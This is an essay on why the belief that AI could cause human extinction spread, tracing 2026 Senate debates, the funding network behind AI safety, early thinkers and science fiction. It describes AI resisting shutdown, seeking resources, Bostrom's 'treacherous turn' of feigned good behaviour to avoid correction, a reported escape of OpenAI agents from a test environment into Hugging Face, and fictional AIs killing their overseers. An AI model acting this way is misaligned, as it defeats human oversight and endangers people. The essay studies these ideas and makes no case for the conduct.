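# Why the belief that AI could cause human extinction spread: science fiction, memes, ideology and the communities behind it

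## The extinction claim and a short chronology of its spread

The extinction claim is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all humans. Some people who accept it think extinction is probable, while others put the chance at a few per cent and consider even that intolerable. Novelists and a few scientists raised the idea long before anyone had built a capable machine. As late as the 1990s, so few people treated it as a practical problem that much of their discussion took place on a handful of internet mailing lists.

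In September 2026 United States senators were debating whether AI could cause human extinction. *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that as recently as April, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had complained at a panel of American and Chinese researchers that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. Over the summer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from a rival company, Anthropic, with a public warning. Three days later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action.

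On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Any single senator can block this shortcut, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. He feared that such an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. A week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled legislation to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

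Many in Washington remained unconvinced. President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The top Democrat on one House or Senate committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." But on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He attributed the delay to a wish for higher safety standards, not to any particular incident. Two days later Sanders returned to the Senate floor and declared AI a "national emergency".

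### What the claim says, and what it leaves out

People worry about AI for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with extinction. In his December speech, Sanders distinguished the risk of total destruction from AI's threats to jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democratic institutions, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). A person can hold any of these other worries and still think the extinction claim absurd, so when tracing the belief, it is easy to mistake hostility to AI for it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Americans were growing more negative about AI over jobs, power bills and data centers well before extinction entered mainstream conversation.

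The two camps have also fought over whether the word "safety" covers bias. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American documents, both presented as being about safety. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination as a safety failure, so a hiring algorithm that marks down women is unsafe even when it runs as its makers intended. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, was concerned mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage. A system could meet one document's standard and fail the other's. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then vice president, argued for the Blueprint's view, asking whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes.

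Extinction is harder to separate from misuse. In misuse, a person wants to cause harm and AI helps them do it, for instance by designing a biological weapon. In the argument most particular to the extinction claim, people lose control of a system they built, and nobody wants the harm that follows. But a sufficiently bad engineered pathogen might also kill everyone, and Axios explains "doom" as covering both weapons used by people and machines that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown.

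The same looseness affects p(doom), the half-joking notation for a person's own probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend), gives more than 10 per cent, but within the next decade. Amodei gives a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Newspapers tend to list these figures together as though they measured the same thing. Inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can also be a way of expressing deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but to an outsider it sounds like a measured failure rate, which would be far too high for an aircraft.

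### The core argument

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. (Politicians use the word more broadly. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill that WLRN quotes covers systems that merely "match" human cognitive performance, as well as any with enough capability to dominate humans.)

Suppose developers build such a system and give it a goal that differs somewhat from what people really want. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy, money and computing power, and harder to reach once someone has switched the system off. A capable enough system would therefore have reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering with it, whatever its goal, even if nobody had given it a desire for power or a fear of death. If it could also plan, persuade and engineer far better than people can, people would fail to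 stop it. They might then die as a side effect, because the system had used the land or energy they depend on for something else, much as a road crew kills the beetles in a field without any hostility toward them.

Critics dispute several steps in this argument. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programs it in. Defenders answer that no such drive is necessary, since a system that can reason about its goal can work out that it can't achieve that goal if it is switched off. Other critics doubt that AI will ever reach the necessary capabilities, or think that it will improve slowly enough for people to correct mistakes.

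### Three scientists, before there was a movement

Turing made parts of this argument before the microchip industry existed. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, he asked listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and consider the consequences. He thought that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, referring to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. In another broadcast that year, he said people might keep machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, and described the danger as "remote but not astronomically remote".

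It is hard to say how seriously Turing meant the prediction. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed it as "comic-strip stuff", and other scholars read it as satire of intellectuals who feared for their positions. Joking or not, Turing argued only that machines with greater intelligence would take control, and he did not say what would then happen to humans.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science* in 1960. He warned that machines that learn may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, and do so faster than the programmers can follow. Such a machine follows its rules even when they differ from what its owners intended. He imagined a machine playing a war game under rules for victory that do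 not match what the country really wants. It might win on points by sacrificing the nation's survival. He also cited the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom obeys his order to fetch water and continues until he nearly drowns.

The third step is the claim that machines could improve quickly. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them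 how to keep it under control.

Good supported building an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on doing so early. Later readers remember his proviso about control. He found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made that point.

By 1965 the three men had between them described most of the modern argument, including the badly chosen goal, runaway improvement and the loss of control. The main thing missing was the general claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek resources and resist shutdown. Yet very little happened for decades. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky occasionally voiced concern but did not call for action. This delay is hard to explain if the argument was persuasive by itself. Believers can reply that there was nothing to be alarmed about when computers could barely hold a conversation, and critics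 that the argument had no audience until somebody assembled one.

The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was the first organisation to take up the cause. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's 1965 proposal and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), also at the institute, list earlier authors on the subject, from Turing through Minsky to the novelist Vernor Vinge.

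The rationalist community is the network that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members wanted to reason better and took an early interest in AI. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Some of them are also longtermists, who believe the long-run future should weigh heavily in moral choices now. For longtermists, the harm of extinction includes the loss of all future generations as well as the deaths of everyone alive, so even a small chance of it can matter more than problems that are certain and present.

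### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler publishes the essay "Darwin among the Machines", predicting that machines will hold supremacy over the world. |
| 1920 | Karel Čapek publishes *R.U.R.*, a play in which manufactured workers rise against humanity. |
| 1951 | Turing says on BBC radio that thinking machines would at some stage take control. |
| 1960 | Wiener warns in *Science* that learning machines may baffle their programmers. |
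| 1965 | Good describes the "intelligence explosion". |
| 2000 | Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, publishes the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". |
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. |
| 2023 | Open letters in March and May call for a halt to advanced AI training and for global priority to extinction risk. |
| October 2025 | Hundreds of public figures call for a ban on developing superintelligence. |
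| July 2026 | OpenAI reveals that its AI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic. |
| 16–23 September 2026 | Senators debate a "kill switch" bill; Sanders and Casar unveil a bill to ban superintelligence. |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks. |

### Six accounts of the spread, and two questions

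Writers give six main explanations for how the claim spread from the mailing lists to the Senate. Some say that a small network of communities and wealthy funders built the audience by paying for the research and advocacy. Others say that novels and films had already made the story familiar to the public when engineers began to tell it. A third group treats the claim as a meme in the biologist Richard Dawkins's original sense, an idea that people copy from one another and that survives according to how well it gets copied. A fourth sees an ideology or a secular religion, with an approaching end of the world and a promised paradise. A fifth points to the AI industry, which may profit when investors and governments believe that its products are powerful enough to be dangerous. Believers themselves say that they changed their minds after hearing the arguments and watching the systems improve.

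One person's history can fit several of these. A Senate aide might have seen *The Terminator* at fourteen, read a briefing from a donor-funded institute at thirty, and taken the matter seriously only after the attack on Hugging Face.

All six explain why people believe the claim, which does not by itself settle whether it is true. Someone who fears nuclear war because of a film has a poor reason, but nuclear missiles do exist. A researcher can also reach the extinction claim sincerely, after years of careful thought and with no money at stake, and still be wrong about what machines will do.

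## The view that a small network of communities and funders spread it

On this account, the extinction claim reached engineers, and later politicians, through people who mostly knew one another. They met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Over the next thirty years, they and their recruits set up blogs, institutes, conferences, companies and grant programmes, funded largely by a few technology entrepreneurs. The philosopher Émile Torres spent ten years in this network and is now one of its harshest critics. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came directly out of this network. Torres thinks that without its ideas, people would almost certainly not be talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work people do.

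### From a mailing list to an institute

The Extropians were a group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Two Californian graduate students, Max More and Tom Bell, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and a mailing list followed in 1991. Subscribers discussed cryonics, digital money and copying minds into computers, and most of them looked forward to superintelligence. The subscribers included Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University; Nick Bostrom, then a Swedish graduate student in London; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager in Chicago who had left school after eighth grade.

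The novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Yudkowsky read Vinge and welcomed the prospect. In 1996 he published an essay online urging people to create superhuman intelligence as fast as they could, and in 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute to do so, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins.

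At the time he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. Over the next few years he came to believe that a machine could understand what people value and still pursue something else. In essays from 2008 he described his horror at realising that his project might have killed everyone if it had worked. The institute switched from trying to hasten superintelligence to studying how to make it safe.

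The man who did most to spread the claim began with the opposite view, which his friends shared and his donors were funding. Social pressure or money alone can't easily explain why he changed his mind. But the Extropians had already given him the premise that superintelligence was possible and might come soon. Very few people outside those circles accepted that premise in 2000, and the claim makes no sense without it.

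### Blogs and a Harry Potter story

In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias as a group blog, sponsored by the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had set up at Oxford the year before. Yudkowsky wrote for the blog almost daily for two years, and in 2009 he moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong. Most of them are about probability, evidence and self-deception, and they present AI as the subject where bad reasoning would do the most harm. A reader drawn by the psychology might therefore spend months learning to trust Yudkowsky's judgement before reaching his views on extinction. He explained that he had found it hopeless to discuss AI with people who had not first learned to think about it carefully.

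Not all readers came to agree with Yudkowsky. In 2008 he and Hanson debated at length whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought progress would come gradually, from many competing firms, and he has remained a sceptic.

In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction in which Harry, raised by an Oxford professor, applies the scientific method to magic. By 2015 it ran to more than 600,000 words. The plot has little to do with AI, but Yudkowsky's notes to readers pointed them to LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit the story and his essays on AI with shaping their decision to enter the field. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism, approved $28,000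 to give printed copies to teenagers who had won medals at mathematics olympiads.

LessWrong's reader surveys from these years are among the few that recorded how people had found the site, and the Harry Potter story was one of the most common answers. The surveys cover only readers who stayed and chose to fill in a long questionnaire, so they are weak evidence about engineers in general.

### The Singularity Summits and DeepMind

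From 2006 to 2012 the Singularity Institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which brought its staff together with scientists and investors. The institute's most important early donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who eventually gave more than $1 million.

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, belonged to the same online world. He wrote a doctoral thesis titled *Machine Super Intelligence*, and the institute's Canadian branch awarded him a $10,000 prize. In London he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who was then studying neuroscience. Both men spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco, hoping to reach Thiel. According to Cade Metz's 2021 book *Genius Makers*, Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess at a party in Thiel's house instead of asking for money, and Thiel invited him back to present his company, DeepMind. Thiel became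 its first large investor. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped build Skype and had read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million, after the founders insisted on an ethics board.

In a 2011 interview published on LessWrong, Legg named AI as his top risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He and Hassabis had heard the argument that superintelligence might kill everyone and had concluded that careful people should build it. In February 2023 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades trying to prevent uncontrolled AGI.

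### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom had been turning the mailing-list arguments into academic papers since the late 1990s. A 2003 paper contained his best-known thought experiment, in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes everything, including people, to make more of them. In 2008 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had spoken at the previous year's summit, made a general argument that Turing, Wiener and Good had left out, that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

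*Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in July 2014, combined these ideas. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, to avoid correction, and stops once it is strong enough to resist. Tests on the weak system would therefore be falsely reassuring. Little of this would have surprised a regular reader of LessWrong, but it now came in a university press book by an Oxford professor, which an engineer could mention at work without having to explain LessWrong.

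In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, and Bill Gates praised it. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had read on the subject.

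The book doesn't fully explain Musk's conversion, because he had discussed the danger of AI with Hassabis before it was published. Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that the two had met at Musk's rocket factory a couple of years before the book came out. When Musk said that a colony on Mars would give humans a refuge, Hassabis replied that an AI could follow them there. Musk invested in DeepMind and said he did so partly to keep an eye on it.

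Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, who had led Google's deep-learning project and was then at Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in a review that Bostrom was too quick to infer near-omnipotence from great intelligence. Inside effective altruism, however, the book became essential reading. It still was in July 2023, according to the Anchorage Daily News. By then, Stanford's AI alignment group had stopped giving away copies, after a racist message Bostrom wrote in the 1990s resurfaced that January.

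### Puerto Rico, OpenAI and Anthropic

Meanwhile, Tallinn was using his fortune to set up institutions. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price and said he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The following year they founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2014 Tallinn helped the physicist Max Tegmark and others start the Future of Life Institute.

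The new institute's first big event was a private conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Hassabis, Legg, Bostrom and Musk came, as did Stuart Russell, the co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Russell's presence showed other academics that the topic was respectable. The organisers published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, which was easier because it did not mention extinction. Within days Musk pledged $10 million, and that July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, contributed over $1 million of that. For the first time, computer scientists with no connection to Yudkowsky could get substantial grants to work on the problem he worked on.

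In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed better for somebody other than Google to develop it first. That summer the two had dinner in Menlo Park with the engineers Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and in December they announced OpenAI with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI has since said that it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found the company. Fear of Google was at least as prominent in his email, though he would have had less reason to mind who built AI if he had thought it harmless.

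In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, and co-founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round of $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a committed effective altruist, invested about $500 million in the company.

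So Torres is broadly right about where the companies came from. Google and Microsoft invested billions later, for commercial reasons. But a history of founders and funders doesn't explain how the thousands of engineers they hired came to their views, or why anyone outside the industry listened.

### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* tries to explain how the network reproduces itself. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three Princeton colleagues published it in *First Monday* in April 2024. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had often met members of the network, who seemed tightly knit but marginal there. Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund in 2022, and it had committed about $132 million by that summer. Ahmed wanted to see how such money would affect a group that was already so well placed.

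Ahmed explained in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the researchers began with the fund's grantees and looked at who did AI safety work, which disciplines they came from and how they had joined. Most had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, and some were philosophers or physicists. Many had read the same blogs and the same few books: *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's works on effective altruism.

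The study calls this group an "epistemic community", meaning one with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Political scientists usually use a stricter definition, which requires professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies this standard definition to AI researchers in general. The usual example is the group of American and Soviet arms-control experts who convinced their governments to limit missile defences in 1972. A group could meet the study's looser definition without any recognised expertise. Much of the argument between the AI safety community's critics and defenders is about whether it also meets the stricter one.

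Ahmed and her colleagues identify four mechanisms. The first is building a community online through forums and career advice. 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of effective altruism, ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. AI safety ranked high on all three, so the service's job board sent readers to OpenAI, Anthropic and eventually the British government. The forums gave newcomers a place to discuss AI safety without embarrassment. Ahmed kept meeting people who wore effective altruism T-shirts but told her they didn't really agree with the ideas and just liked the community.

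The second is forecasting. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy compared trends in computing power with rough estimates of how much the human brain uses, and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Even a very uncertain date lets students plan careers around what had been a philosophical possibility. Ahmed adds that the community has set up its own polling organisations, whose figures on how many people fear AI reach journalists and officials.

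The third mechanism is the community's research, much of which appears on forums without formal peer review, so people build on one another's work within days. The fourth is prize competitions. In 2022 one contest offered $20,000 for short arguments that would persuade policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers that AI safety is important. This is among the clearest evidence of deliberate persuasion. But that September the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own probability estimates, whether down or up. People who only wanted to spread a message would have had no reason to reward arguments against it. FTX collapsed before the fund paid any of these prizes.

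The study describes well how members recruit, publish and find work, but it can't measure how many people changed their minds or why. Its sample also starts from a funder's list of grantees, so it is bound to include people with funding. It would leave out someone who read about a language model in 2023, became alarmed and never applied for a grant.

### What the money paid for

The July 2023 article in the Anchorage Daily News, reprinted from the Washington Post, reported that Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of talent to work on the problem of rogue AI, including think tanks, YouTube channels, scholarships and prizes. Its university fellowship paid student organisers up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and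 Europe within eighteen months. At Stanford, two professors received more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative on existential risk. The article is not fully independent of the *First Monday* study. It quotes Ahmed, who told Overthink that her team's work had partly inspired the Post's coverage, but the figures don't depend on her.

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute an amount of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu that the institute valued at about $665 million. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving also funds.

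Some of the money buys access to people with audiences of their own. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the *First Monday* issue, told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Ahmed said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropists also pay for journalists to work in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists already share the community's view of AI when they arrive. She estimated that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field. By 2026 the outreach included training online content creators, who can reach people who don't read policy reports. This training came too late to explain why the belief spread among engineers, but it may influence the public.

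Even so, the field is small. Stephen McAleese counted about 400 full-time workers at its organisations in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. A network of that size could plausibly supply ideas to a few companies and several Senate offices, but it could not have persuaded most Americans individually.

The field also no longer has one main donor. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of funding and publications, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes. Investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups and expect a return. Believers can take this as a sign that outsiders examined the case and found it sound. Ahmed would say that officials had been listening to the network, though both could be true of the same government.

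Open Philanthropy has been candid about its aims. Its spokesman Mike Levine said it funded work on these risks because others were neglecting them as speculative, and compared this with its work on pandemics before the coronavirus. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that the subject offered little money or status. Open Philanthropy paid people to study it in order to change that, and succeeded. The same could be said of most philanthropy, including the funding that built up early research on climate change.

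### Did the network persuade people or gather them?

A community for people who fear AI attracts people who already fear it, so its members' beliefs don't show that it changed anyone's mind. Evidence that the network spread the belief would have to include people who joined unconvinced and were persuaded later.

Some people who doubted the risk came to take it seriously after contact with the network. When Gabriel Mukobi first heard that AI could wipe out humanity, he was a Stanford sophomore on a gap year whose cause was animal welfare, and he found the idea hard to believe. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and two years later he was running its AI alignment group. His path closely resembles the one that Ahmed and her colleagues invent for a hypothetical student at the start of their paper. Karnofsky is a more consequential example. In 2012 he published a long critique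 of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong and declined to recommend it to donors. By 2016, after years of talking to people in the network and to AI researchers outside it, he had changed his mind and begun to direct one of the largest fortunes in philanthropy toward the problem.

But Mukobi also says that by 2022 AI was advancing all around him in ways that made the warnings look prescient. Two older Stanford scholars were involved with the same club, grant and class but reached different conclusions. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, found the arguments persuasive and remarked that nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried. Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, thought a machine takeover was "not happening", because too many humans would remain in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. ChatGPT shifted his view a little, convincing him that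 there should be room to think about AI safety.

The timing also suggests that money was not driving the spread. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, which ended the Future Fund, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days later. Interest then grew sharply, even though the most lavish new funder had disappeared. Ahmed had asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the community had dissolved by 2023, but by 2024 she was telling Hendrix that it was bigger than ever. In a conversation with Overthink, she still says money played a large part, and she doubts that the ideas would have reached the public without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. But she also says that ChatGPT's release suddenly made sceptics on the community's fringes very concerned.

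The two explanations are more compatible than either side tends to admit. ChatGPT made millions of people wonder where AI was heading, and the network had spent twenty years preparing an answer. The Future of Life Institute wrote the open letter of March 2023. The Center for AI Safety, which had received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy a few months earlier, wrote the one-sentence statement on extinction in May. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning, did not depend on these groups to understand the technology, but when Bengio wanted to sign a warning, the groups had already written one.

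Wiener's warning of 1960 also came long before LessWrong existed. Wang concludes that existential risk is inherent in how people conceive of AI, since a machine that can exceed its designers might always escape their control. If so, someone would probably have made the case for extinction risk in 2023 whatever Yudkowsky had done. But they would have had fewer trained colleagues, and probably no sympathetic founders at the three leading laboratories.

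### What the separate institutions cost

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". So the community created its own training schemes, forums and sources of funding, which let it move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

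It also meant that the people most likely to object were often not part of the discussion. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in mainstream venues, a common reply was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. When Mukobi announced his Stanford group, he wrote that "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". He was worried about the reputation of a field that some considered sketchy, but those professors were the people on campus best able to tell his students if the argument was wrong.

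Edwards noticed that authors on the forums revise their posts in response to comments, which works as a kind of peer review. But most of the commenters share the same starting assumptions. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. This suggests that the field is open about its doubts but does little to have outsiders test its work. However, with only ten papers and one person coding them, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 per cent, and the finding concerns technical research, not the extinction argument itself.

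Similar habits turn up among the critics. Jenna Burrell, the other editor of the *First Monday* issue, told Hendrix that she had put it together because papers about power in AI, including one of her own, were struggling to get accepted at computing conferences. The contributors reviewed one another's work in a process Metcalf called "supportive". Some earlier reviewers had complained that the papers were too negative about the AI community, or generalised too much about the people in it. The editors took this as pressure not to criticise, much as safety researchers had taken computer science departments' indifference as a failure to think ahead.

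## The view that the fear comes from science fiction

On this account, people find the extinction claim plausible partly because they grew up watching fictional computers turn on their makers, long before any engineer warned them about it. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is struck by how much *The Terminator* influences debate about them. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes him wondering whether anyone would fear such weapons if films had not shown robots trying to exterminate humanity. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who rejects the extinction claim, says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* that "pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking".

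The best argument for this account is the age of the plot in which artificial beings replace humanity. Philip Ball traces it in Prospect to the early nineteenth century, so whoever first imagined that this might happen can't have got the idea from watching software improve.

### What the machines want

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student named Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and abandons him in disgust. The creature is a living being, not a machine. He wants company rather than power, and he turns to murder after people repeatedly flee from him or attack him. Victor agrees to build him a mate but tears her apart half-finished, because he fears the pair might breed "a race of devils" that would threaten humanity's existence. People who want to pause AI research today give much the same reason.

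Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. He applied Darwin's theory, then four years old, to steam engines. He argued that machines were improving much faster than animals ever had, with people doing the breeding by building better ones. Eventually, he thought, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler's machines take over without having any desires, because people find them useful and keep tending them. He urged his readers to destroy every one. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar has convinced a country's citizens that machines might become conscious, and they have scrapped almost everything invented in the previous 271 years.

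Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, a company makes robots from artificial flesh and sells them as cheap workers and soldiers. They have no wishes of their own until one of the company's scientists secretly alters some of them to be more like people. The altered robots come to despise their masters as less capable than themselves and want to rule. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

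Once real computers existed, writers began to tell stories in which the job given to a machine leads to the trouble. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970, the United States puts a computer in charge of its nuclear weapons to prevent war. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes control of the world so that people can no longer start wars. When its makers try to regain control, it kills enough people to end the resistance and offers the rest a choice between peace under its rule and death.

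HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), wants to complete a space mission. Two astronauts doubt its reliability and discuss disconnecting it, so it kills four of the five people on board. In Arthur C. Clarke's accompanying novel, the cause is conflicting orders. HAL's makers designed it to report information accurately but then told it to hide the voyage's purpose from the crew.

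Skynet, in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), is an American defence computer that comes to see all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war to destroy them. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet attacks in self-defence after its operators panic at its self-awareness and try to switch it off. The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) need people alive because they farm human bodies for energy, humans having blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. They keep the captives' minds busy with a simulated world.

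These works have less in common than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. Only Čapek's robots and Skynet set out to exterminate humanity. Colossus wants to govern people, and Butler's machines end up keeping them much as people keep livestock. Fiction also has many friendly machines, such as the android Data in *Star Trek* and the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), which helps lunar colonists win their independence. In *beyond robopocalypticism*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2013) asks why the uprising became the politically important story when Hollywood offered so many others. She suspects that people were already uneasy about machines that kill on their own. If so, that unease made stories about uprisings more memorable.

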